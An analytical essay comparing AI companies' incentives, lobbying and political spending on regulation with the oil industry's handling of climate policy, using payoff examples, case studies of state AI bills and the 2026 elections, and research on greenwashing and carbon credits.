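With these numbers, the company releases whenever the risk is below 2 percent, but society is better off waiting whenever it is above 0.2 percent. The company's interest therefore conflicts with the public's when the risk is between 0.2 and 2 percent.

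The problem disappears if the company is worth more than the harm it could do and the law makes it pay in full. A $500 billion company could, in principle, pay for the internet takeover that Amodei described, but a $5 billion start-up could not. If the start-up took the 1 percent gamble above, its own average loss would be only $50 million. Exempting small developers from safety rules therefore has a drawback, although few of them can afford to train models capable of so much damage.

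The example counts only money. Executives might also lose their reputations, go to prison or die in the catastrophe, and these risks could make a company more careful than financial incentives alone would. But nobody knows the true probabilities, and a manager eager to release a model can easily settle on a low estimate.

The oil industry's harm is also too large for it to pay for easily. A company that sold a billion barrels a year would owe about $116 billion for them at the middle estimate. But each barrel does only a little of the harm, so a government can charge for each one and the company can pay out of its sales. An AI company might cause no catastrophe for ten years and then cause one that bankrupts it in a day, so a government that waits for the harm will be too late to collect.

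### The race between developers

AI companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma may also put each other's survival at risk. In a hypothetical example, two companies would each earn $20 billion a year if they moved at the same speed. If one races while the other holds back, the racer earns $32 billion and the careful company $8 billion. Each company that races adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies, each worth $500 billion. One company's racing therefore costs each of them $10 billion on average. The table shows each company's earnings minus these average losses.

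| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A holds back | A: $20 billion, B: $20 billion | A: −$2 billion, B: $22 billion |
| Company A races | A: $22 billion, B: −$2 billion | A: $0, B: $0 |

A company that starts racing wins $12 billion of business and accepts $10 billion of extra risk, so it is $2 billion better off whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and end up with nothing, when they could have had $20 billion each if neither raced. Each ignores the $10 billion of risk it creates for its rival and the harm to everyone else. If a disaster would cost society $5 trillion, each company that races adds $100 billion to society's expected losses.

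The limit on what a company can lose also affects whether it races. If each company had $700 billion at stake, racing would cost it $14 billion in extra risk and bring in only $12 billion, so both would hold back without any law.

Now suppose a law fines companies $3 billion for racing. A company that races while its rival holds back earns $19 billion, less than the $20 billion it would earn by holding back too. If its rival races, the company loses $3 billion by racing but only $2 billion by holding back. Both companies therefore hold back, and neither pays the fine. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the fine has to be $6 billion to have the same effect.

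People in the industry describe their situation in similar terms. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from stepping back alone, Axios reported. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but waited, partly to avoid starting a race. He said the choice had "real commercial consequences" but did not put a figure on them.

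Oil companies compete too, but they lose less by falling behind. One company's oil is much like another's, so a firm that pumps less this year can still sell its oil next year. The first AI company to reach a new capability may win customers, talented staff, data and influence over industry standards, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The same survey notes that drug makers also race to market but rarely compete by cutting safety tests, because they need a regulator's approval to sell a drug and face enormous legal claims if it proves dangerous.

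### A rival beyond the law's reach

An American law can't directly stop a Chinese company from racing. Suppose a foreign company races and adds the same two percentage points of risk. If both American companies also race, the total risk is 6 percent and each loses $10 billion on average. If a law makes both hold back, the risk is 2 percent and each earns $10 billion on average, minus whatever the foreign rival takes from them. The American companies would still prefer the law unless the rival took more than $20 billion from each, which is everything they earn before expected losses from the risk.

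But the answer depends on the size of the risk. If each racing company adds just half a percentage point to the risk, the American companies are better off with the law only if the foreign rival takes less than $5 billion from each. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will therefore find the argument about China much more persuasive, so some of the dispute over China is about how dangerous AI is.

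The number of serious competitors also matters. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier, and said China's position would depend on its access to chips. By July 2026, according to Axios, Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap. Still, a government can monitor a handful of AI companies more easily than it can monitor the world's oil producers, many of which are state-owned.

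### Why a common rule is worth less to an oil company

Oil producers can already limit output together through OPEC+, a group of oil-exporting countries, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, that sets joint production targets. Reuters' *Oil on track to snap three-week losing streak over supply fears* (2026) reported an agreement in principle to keep the current targets until at least the end of March 2027. Private oil companies benefit from the resulting higher prices without having to join. AI companies have no such group, and Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government support.

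Small cuts in output can raise oil producers' profits, but the cuts that climate policy requires are too deep to do so. Suppose producers sell 100 million barrels a day at $90 each and spend $40 to produce each one. They earn $5 billion a day. If they cut output by 5 percent and the price rises to $100, they earn $5.7 billion. If a climate rule cut output by 70 percent, the price would have to reach about $207 to keep their profits at $5 billion. Long before the price got that high, many drivers would have switched to electric cars. If the government used a carbon tax instead, it would collect much of the higher price.

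A rule that applies to every AI company could leave each one with its share of a growing market. The companies would receive some of their income later, but they would face less risk of being destroyed by a disaster. A similar rule for oil companies permanently reduces their sales, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

This difference depends on what AI executives believe. To an executive who thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, a rule that slows every company down postpones income without improving safety. That executive has as much reason to fight the rule as an oil company has to fight a carbon limit.

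### Harm that brings in revenue

A catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it, but many ordinary harms from AI would not. Job loss is the clearest case. Suppose an AI subscription that sells for $10,000 a year replaces an employee who earned $60,000 a year. Each year, the AI company gains $10,000, the employer saves $50,000, and the worker loses $60,000 until they find another job. The AI company can't protect the worker's job and still make that sale.

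O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that competition, profit and speed push AI development away from safety. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who predicts "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eliminate. Job loss also differs from pollution because part of what the worker loses becomes someone else's gain. A government can tax that gain and compensate the worker, but it cannot compensate so simply for a damaged climate.

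AI companies have been willing to discuss compensation. Anthropic proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and Resources reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a public fund to share the profits of AI. These proposals fit the companies' incentives because compensation lets them keep selling systems that replace workers, while a limit on automation would directly reduce their sales.

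A company's incentive to encourage compulsive use depends on how it makes money. Meta's internal research found that Instagram harmed some teenagers' mental health, but the company kept designing features it knew to be addictive, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Instagram sells advertising, so it earns more the longer people stay. A chatbot that carries advertising would have the same incentive. If customers pay a fixed monthly fee, the company pays for the computing power used in each extra hour and earns nothing more from it, although a user who feels unable to stop is more likely to renew.

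Copyright is different again. A developer that trains a model on books without paying for them saves the licence fee at the authors' expense. The developer could pay and still sell the model, so it is like a factory that refuses to buy a filter for its chimney. A model trained only on licensed books might cost more or perform worse, which gives the developer a reason to resist paying.

These incentives help explain why so many of the cases of evasion that Birhane and colleagues found involved privacy, copyright, competition or labour law. Breaking the rules in those areas often saves or earns money immediately without endangering the company's survival.

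### Where the incentives match

The comparison with oil works well for some AI harms and poorly for others.

| | Oil and climate | AI catastrophe | AI job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company remove the harm and keep the sale? | No | To some extent | Rarely |
| Does the harm hurt the company? | Very little | Yes, up to the company's value | Very little |
| When does most of the harm come? | Over decades and centuries | Possibly within years | As customers adopt AI |
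| Would a common rule benefit the companies? | Rarely | Yes, if they believe the risk is large | Rarely |

Judging by incentives alone, AI companies are likely to resist limits on automation about as hard as oil companies resisted limits on carbon. They are likely to be more open to rules to prevent catastrophes, provided the rules also bind their competitors. But they would still want those rules to be weaker than the public needs, because they would bear only part of the losses from a very large disaster.

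How much weaker these incentives are for AI companies depends partly on what safety costs them, and outsiders know little about that. A developer could measure the cost of a particular safeguard by offering the same model with and without it and comparing performance and sales. The comparison with oil would lose much of its force if most safeguards cost a few percent of revenue, and would become stronger if customers left for less restricted models.

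The recent training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic offer another test of how much AI companies lose by slowing down. If most of their customers stayed, companies lose less than executives say. But a short delay can't show how much a company would lose in a year-long one, especially if competitors slowed down at the same time.

Once Anthropic and OpenAI are listed on the stock market, researchers could also repeat Meng and Rode's comparison of share prices and betting odds for an AI safety bill. If the companies' shares rose when a strict bill became more likely, investors would be treating the bill as protection from competitors or from disaster. The shares of smaller AI developers that the bill exempted could show which. Those shares should fall if investors expect the bill mainly to protect the leaders from competition, and rise if they expect it mainly to reduce the risk of disaster.

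## Which companies oppose, hedge or support regulation

Companies in the same industry often want different things from a government. *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of why some firms support costly climate rules, describes two companies that made aluminium in the United States. Alcoa had long advocated effective climate policy, while Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the Waxman-Markey bill became law. AI companies also disagree, so a forecast about the whole industry may fit Meta but not Anthropic.

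### How companies choose a side

According to *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling, 2015), a company's choice depends on whether a policy would leave it better or worse off and on how much pressure for regulation it feels.

| | Weak pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Company expects to lose | Opposes | Hedges |
| Company expects to gain | Stays out | Supports |

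Hedging means preparing for regulation, or partly supporting it, while protecting the existing business. Meckling developed the idea by studying how companies behaved while the European Union designed its market in emissions permits. Meckling thought hedging was becoming more common.

An example shows why pressure matters. Suppose a rule would cost a company $100 million as drafted, but $60 million if the company helped rewrite it. Fighting the rule instead would cut its chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

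| Chance of passing if nobody fights | Average cost of fighting | Average cost of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 10% × $100 million = $10 million | 30% × $60 million = $18 million |
| 90 percent | 70% × $100 million = $70 million | 90% × $60 million = $54 million |

The company opposes the rule when the rule is unlikely to pass and hedges when it is likely to. It dislikes the rule equally in both cases, so a change in its position doesn't necessarily mean its opinion of the rule has changed.

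### Oil companies and power companies

*Transition, hedge, or resist?* (Green, Hadden, Hale and Mahdavi, 2021) compares what oil companies said about climate change with what they did. It analyses 1,747 earnings calls from 2004 to 2019 alongside six measures of each company's operations, including its emissions, energy efficiency and low-carbon energy deals.

The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren't cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*, a summary of the research, reports that the two had little to do with each other. European companies such as Shell and BP opposed climate policy less than Exxon and Chevron did. But even Shell and Norway's Equinor, among the most ambitious, were only hedging. They invested a little in wind, solar and electric vehicles and kept most of their business in oil and gas.

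Companies that operated in markets with stricter environmental rules and more public pressure were more likely to resist than to hedge, which fits Meckling's account poorly. Companies with many refineries were also more likely to resist. Refineries may explain part of the result, because tougher climate policy would force their owners to make expensive changes to the refineries or write them off. In the example above, a company that could save only $5 million by helping to rewrite the rule would fight it even if the rule had a 90 percent chance of passing. The study covered only ten large companies, though, so a few unusual ones could affect the pattern.

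Electric utilities allow a larger test because they sell the same product but make it from different fuels. In *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2016) studied lobbying on the main climate bills in Congress in 2009 and 2010. Of the 1,655 power producers in their data, 4.9 percent lobbied on the Waxman-Markey bill and fewer lobbied on each of three other bills. They estimated how a company's chance of lobbying varied with how much electricity it made from each fuel.

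Companies that made more power from renewables or natural gas were more likely to lobby. The estimates imply that making ten times as much renewable power would raise a company's 5 percent chance of lobbying on Waxman-Markey to about 7 percent. Coal made no clear difference once the estimates accounted for other fuels.

Coal-burning utilities had a lot to lose, but they preferred to lobby through trade associations. Stopping a law helps all of them, so they had reason to share the effort. Companies likely to benefit wanted particular provisions for themselves and lobbied individually. Looking only at companies' own lobbying therefore underestimates the opposition.

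Brulle's totals for climate lobbying could not separate spending against climate policy from spending for it. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimate that companies listed on American stock exchanges spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. The opponents have more carbon-intensive businesses, and the supporters produce more green inventions. Trade associations are not listed companies, so the averages leave out lobbying through them, which was the method coal-burning utilities preferred.

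### Two early splits

BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996 and Shell left in 1998, which weakened the coalition but was closer to hedging than to full support for regulation. Both companies were based in Europe, where governments were more determined to cut emissions. In a speech at Stanford University in May 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, argued that companies should act on climate change before the science was conclusive. But both companies kept expanding their oil and gas business and remained members of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which continued to oppose the Kyoto Protocol.

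Carmakers split over emissions rules in 2019, when the Trump administration planned to freeze national standards for new cars and California wanted to keep tightening its own. In July, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut emissions from new cars by about 3.7 percent a year. The Justice Department responded by opening an antitrust investigation of the four companies, then dropped it the following February. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler took the administration's side in court. General Motors withdrew within weeks of Joe Biden's election in 2020, and the other two withdrew soon after he took office.

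All seven companies sold cars in the same country under the same rules. The three that changed sides had learned little about the cost of cleaner cars since 2019, but they now expected a government that would require such cars.

### Supporting a rule in public and opposing it through an association

The dispute over methane is the best documented of the three. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas wells and pipelines. The Obama administration set limits on leaks from new facilities in 2016, the Trump administration moved to remove them, and Congress restored them in 2021. Drahos's *Breaking ranks* follows the industry through all three stages using 71 confidential interviews, including 28 with people from oil and gas companies and trade associations. It also draws on thousands of pages of internal documents that a congressional inquiry released.

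Under Obama, more than thirty companies publicly opposed the limits or asked for weaker ones. A few privately wanted federal rules, but none said so publicly. "We weren't going to take on API," one executive recalled. Companies that openly disagreed with their trade associations risked losing influence over other issues, because the associations could shut them out of meetings. Many also feared that any concession would lead to more regulation.

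Under Trump, 12 companies publicly supported federal rules on methane leaks, starting with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. Leaks had become cheaper to find and fix, and many large companies were already reducing theirs. Some also wanted one national standard instead of different rules in every state. Smaller producers accused the large ones of trying to put them out of business, which the supporters denied. David Sacks now makes a similar accusation against large AI companies.

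Drahos considers pressure from outside the industry perhaps the most important cause. In 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets wrote to oil and gas companies about methane. By 2019, a similar appeal had 140 signatories with more than $5.5 trillion. The companies also worried that leaks were ruining the reputation of natural gas. No company could solve that problem alone, because customers and politicians blamed the whole industry.

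Meanwhile, nearly all the industry's trade associations backed removing the limits. A member company could therefore praise the rule in public while its membership fees helped pay for the campaign against it. Suppose the rule would cost a company $40 million. Supporting it publicly earns the company $10 million in goodwill but makes the rule 5 percentage points more likely, an expected cost of $2 million. If the association's campaign makes the rule 30 points less likely, the company gains an expected $12 million. Overall, it ends up $20 million better off than if both it and the association had stayed silent.

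Such a company has little reason to argue with its association, but the interviews suggest that some of the supporters did. One executive said the dispute "almost broke up API". A former official of the Environmental Protection Agency reported that companies generally took the same position in private as in public, though another executive said some did not. The French company Total left API in January 2021, partly because of the dispute over methane, and leaving is better evidence of sincerity than a public statement of support.

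The problem extends beyond oil to utilities. InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022) rated the 25 largest investor-owned American utilities and found that four broadly supported strong climate policy, ten were mixed and 11 obstructed it. YubaNet reported that trade associations generally scored lower than the utilities they represented.

When Biden took office and new limits looked certain, API itself endorsed federal regulation of methane. Its internal documents and public statements show that it did so partly to get "a seat at the table". Drahos calls this strategic support, as opposed to the genuine support of a company that wants the rule. By then both kinds of company publicly supported regulation, so public support no longer distinguished them.

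### AI companies' positions on particular laws

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American test of where AI companies stood on regulation. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued developers for serious harm. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, then signed SB 53, the state's disclosure law, a year later.

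| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse before passage | Signed | Asked for an override |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse before passage | Signed | Asked for an override |
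| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse before passage | Refused | Asked for an override |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Opposed | Opposed | Does not apply | Asked for an override |

Anthropic's record is the most favourable to regulation, but it hedged on SB 1047. It first asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise companies that had not yet caused harm. After they made many of the changes it wanted, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

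OpenAI's record supports the sceptics more strongly. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, but no such law was close to passing. The company later opposed SB 1047 when that bill was close to passing, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In 2025 it asked California's governor to let companies satisfy state requirements by following the EU code or agreements with federal agencies. Its endorsement of four California bills in September 2026 was therefore a real change.

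Elon Musk supported SB 1047, but his company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code and objected to other parts, including the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

New York's RAISE Act shows how companies' positions change as a bill gets weaker and more certain to pass. The governor and lawmakers agreed to soften the bill, for example by cutting the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law when the governor signed it.

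The attempts to override state laws divided the companies most clearly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. A company may have a good reason to want one national rule, as some pipeline companies did with methane. But one of them, Dominion Energy, asked for a standard that was both consistent and rigorous, while the AI ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal safety standard.

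### How much the companies spend on lobbying

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI in 2025. That was about 26 percent of all federal lobbyists and nearly three times as many as in 2022. The count is based on a search of lobbying reports for artificial intelligence, data centres and autonomous vehicles. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, had 91 of these lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

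The count includes anyone who mentioned one of these subjects even once, and many of the clients are hospitals, banks and shops that use AI rather than develop it. Tanglis and O'Grady blame the growth in lobbying for the lack of federal regulation, but the number of lobbyists can't show this because lobbying reports list the bills a client worked on but not which side it took.

Trade associations again make it harder to tell where each company stands. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. The newer AI Infrastructure Coalition includes Meta, Microsoft and Google, along with ExxonMobil. Companies that disagree about safety rules still share an interest in cheap electricity and quick building permits.

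The leading AI companies are spending more on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 22 percent more than in the previous three months and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

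Climate lobbying also peaked when a binding law was close, but spending would rise before a vote whether companies wanted to pass the bill, stop it or change its details. The 2026 elections contradict one advocate's claim to POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

### Rival funds in the 2026 elections

American companies and wealthy people can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, political groups that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks funded by AI money. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president,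 Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to the group, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The condition may matter little, since a gift that pays for a group's other work can free money for campaigns.

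Meta formed its own groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state elections. State legislatures had passed most of the AI laws that worried Meta. Stan's $79 million figure for AI super PACs covers only congressional races, so it leaves out most of Meta's effort.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
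| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation: $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |

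Figures for the last three races come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, which puts the South Carolina total slightly lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

Leading the Future targeted Bores because he had co-written the RAISE Act. The June primary was by far the most expensive contest between the two networks, and by Sledge's count it took about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated the law's co-author without electing an opponent of AI regulation.

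Such a campaign can still work as a threat. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that one aim of the spending was to punish legislators who pushed for state AI rules. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide to work on something else, and that decision would not show up in election results.

Leading the Future did poorly in November. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Neither network did well with Republican candidates, most of whom lost in the closest races. Democrats won control of Congress, and anger about data centres shaped several important contests, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Because the swing was so strong, the results can't show how much the money achieved.

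A fund's own claims of success deserve the same caution. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund and a model for Leading the Future, reported that it had backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races. White (2026) pointed out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and compares the industry with oil and drug companies. The total shows how much the industry can spend, but it combines money from donors trying to defeat each other. The group's broader complaint still applies to both networks, because voters who wanted neither OpenAI's president nor Anthropic's chief executive to influence their choice had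 no fund of similar size.

### Who stopped federal rules

By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all asked for more government oversight. In a letter of September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations also asked the Senate for binding safety standards, written by the government and enforced alongside state laws. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

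The most important opponent was President Trump, who dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance was cautious and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Republicans controlled both houses, so a bill had little chance of passing without the administration's support.

Investors were the best-funded opponents of AI regulation outside government. Investors had pushed companies to accept methane regulation, but Andreessen and Horowitz paid for a campaign against strict AI rules. Their firm had 42 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than Nvidia's 28. Nvidia has fought rules that would limit its sales, including a 2025 proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

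These opponents' influence is harder to judge because Congress has trouble passing technology laws in general. A bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

The companies that now want rules share some of the blame for the lack of them. In August, Public Citizen accused the industry of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after it had blocked regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). The charge is fair to OpenAI and Google, which had opposed SB 1047 and asked for state laws to be overridden, but less fair to Anthropic. OpenAI was especially divided, asking for mandatory national standards while its president, Greg Brockman, helped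 to fund the main campaign for light regulation. OpenAI calls his donations personal, but a legislator deciding whether to support a strict bill has to consider them alongside the company's stated position.

### Whether the type of company predicts its position

Some of the pattern follows from how each company makes money. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many startups, any of which might have to pay for compliance. Meta had released its main models for anyone to download. A developer can't recall such a model or control how people use it, so rules that hold developers responsible for later harm are riskier for Meta. Nvidia sells more chips if AI grows faster.

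Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, yet they disagreed about SB 53 and the ban on state laws. Cost doesn't explain the difference over SB 53, because the law required little new from either company. Both already had safety frameworks, their published policies on the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic's reputation with staff and customers depends more on safety, and its founders may believe more strongly in regulation. With so few companies and laws, nobody can separate these explanations as Kim and colleagues could with more than a thousand power producers.

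Ownership may soon have more influence on AI companies' positions on regulation. Finnegan and Meckling (2026) found in *Fighting the Future* that American companies with more short-term investors oppose climate policy more, because those investors don't want to pay now for later benefits. If the same is true of AI, OpenAI and Anthropic could become less willing to accept costly rules after they sell shares to the public. Their positions would depend partly on who bought the shares and how much control the existing leaders kept.

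State laws could make companies more willing to support national regulation. Meckling and Trachtman found in *The home state effect* that state policies and politics influenced where electric utilities stood on national climate rules. A company that already has to meet a strict state standard loses less from a national one and may want its competitors to face the same requirements. This gives supporters of AI regulation a reason to keep pursuing state laws even if they would prefer a federal one.

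Votes in the new Congress could show what companies want from a national law. A company that backed a bill with strict standards that left state laws in force would probably want the standards themselves, since it would still have to follow different rules in different states. A bill with weak standards that overrode state laws would appeal to a company that mainly wanted less regulation. A company's positions on both bills would reveal more than its position on either one, especially if legislators also asked whether its trade associations agreed and what it had done to persuade those associations.

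The timing of support will also matter. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a company that spends money supporting a strict bill in 2027 can't be accused of just accepting a law that was coming anyway. If the donors to Leading the Future endorse strict rules only once a president who wants them takes office, they will be repeating what API did in 2021.

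## Greenwashing and its counterpart in AI safety

Legislators deciding how strictly to regulate a company often have to rely on what it says about its own conduct, and a company can mislead them without saying anything false. Chevron, for example, keeps a two-acre preserve for a rare butterfly in southern California. Its critics say the company spent little on the preserve but many millions of dollars advertising it on television. The butterflies probably benefited, but viewers could easily have overestimated how much Chevron did for the environment.

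### How oil companies flatter their records

A distant target can have the same effect as a small good deed. An executive who promises zero emissions by 2050 will probably have retired by then, and the promise requires no spending this year. In *Petroleum Companies Need a Credible Climate Plan*, Gordon and Ziman (2018) warned that companies might be delaying action by setting long-term targets that depend on future breakthroughs. They wanted each company to measure its current emissions, forecast future ones from its planned projects, set targets for the next few years and adjust its plan if it fell behind.

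A company can also choose which emissions to count. Accountants divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers the company's own operations, such as drilling and refining. Scope 2 covers the production of the electricity and other supplies it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else, including the burning of the fuel it sells. Gordon and Ziman found that oil companies could pick from several counting methods and did not have to let anyone verify the results.

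Suppose a company produces 100 million barrels of oil a year. Producing each barrel emits 0.05 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and burning it emits another 0.43 tonnes. Over ten years, the company cuts production emissions to 0.04 tonnes per barrel and raises output to 130 million barrels a year.

| What the company counts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production emissions per barrel | 0.05 tonnes | 0.04 tonnes | −20 percent |
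| Total production emissions | 5 million tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes | +4 percent |
| Total emissions, including burning the oil | 48 million tonnes | 61.1 million tonnes | +27 percent |

All three results are correct, but the company will prefer to advertise the first.

ExxonMobil has argued that scope 3 figures can mislead people too. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, quote its example of a power company that burns more of Exxon's natural gas and less coal, so that global emissions fall while Exxon's scope 3 emissions rise. This is a fair point about how to interpret the number, but a poor reason to withhold it, since Exxon could publish the total along with its evidence that the gas replaced coal.

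### Comparing words with spending

Li and colleagues compared the four oil companies' words, strategies and investments from 2009 to 2020 to see whether they were turning into clean energy companies, as some of them suggested.

To measure what the companies said, the study counted 39 terms in their annual reports and adjusted for each report's length. BP's mentions of terms related to climate change rose from 22 to 326, and Shell's mentions of low-carbon energy rose from 59 to 503. Chevron showed no marked increase.

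The study scored the companies' strategies on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. A company scored +1 in a year when it met an indicator, −1 when it did the opposite and 0 when the study found no evidence either way. For example, a pledge to produce less fossil fuel because of climate change scored +1, and a plan to produce more scored −1. In most years every company scored lower on actions than on pledges. The action scores of Chevron and ExxonMobil never rose above zero.

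The investments changed least. From 2010 to September 2018, BP put a little over 2 percent of its capital spending into clean energy, Shell 1.33 percent, and Chevron and ExxonMobil about 0.2 percent each. BP had the most renewable capacity of the four, but it only equalled that of about two large gas power stations.

Some actions contradicted the pledges. In its 2019 annual report, BP promised to shift investment away from oil and gas, but that year it added 58,000 square kilometres to the area where it could explore for them. Shell promised to spend $1 billion to $2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020. It published its spending only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion.

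Li and colleagues concluded that accusations of greenwashing were well founded. Their evidence supports this conclusion for the period they studied, but it has gaps. None of the companies published consistent yearly figures for clean energy, so the researchers took the spending shares from outside sources. Those figures end before BP and Shell announced their net-zero goals, so they can't show whether the companies were starting to act on those goals. ExxonMobil did very little about clean energy but also promised very little, so anyone who looks only for a gap between words and actions would judge it too kindly.

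### Credits for cuts that didn't happen

A company can buy carbon credits instead of cutting its own emissions. Each credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody else avoided or removed, for instance by protecting a forest. The project must be one that would not have gone ahead without the money from selling credits, a requirement specialists call additionality. If the forest was never in danger, the credit is worthless.

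*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The studies either compared the projects with similar places or households outside them, or checked developers' assumptions against published research. About 812 million of the projects' 972 million credits probably did not represent real reductions.

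| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68 percent |
| Preventing deforestation | 25 percent |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16 percent |
| Supplying efficient cookstoves | 11 percent |
| Wind power in China | No clear reduction |
| Better forest management in the United States | No clear reduction |

The rules for American forest projects often compared the carbon stored in a forest with the regional average. If the average forest stored 100 tonnes per hectare and an owner's forest already stored 130, the owner could sell credits for the extra 30 tonnes without changing anything. Owners who had cut few trees for decades therefore had the most reason to join.

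In one experiment in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 households and compared them with 91 households without them. They found no clear difference in how much firewood the two groups used. Two-fifths of the households with new stoves also kept using their old ones.

The overall rate of about 16 percent may not apply to the whole market. The projects in these studies received about a fifth of all credits issued, and the researchers found no suitable studies of some common types, such as capturing gas from landfills. Outside auditors had checked the projects before they received credits, but the rules they applied let developers choose favourable data and assumptions, so even an honest audit could approve a worthless credit.

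In a statement by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024), Toetzke proposed limiting carbon credits to projects that are hard to finance in any other way. This would make credits more expensive and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions.

### From green claims to safety claims

Around 2022, people writing about AI risk on online forums began using the word "safetywashing". They expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more companies and researchers would gain from presenting ordinary work as safety work. They worried that this would lead concerned people to take jobs at harmful companies, and that companies that could easily look safe would have less reason to become safe.

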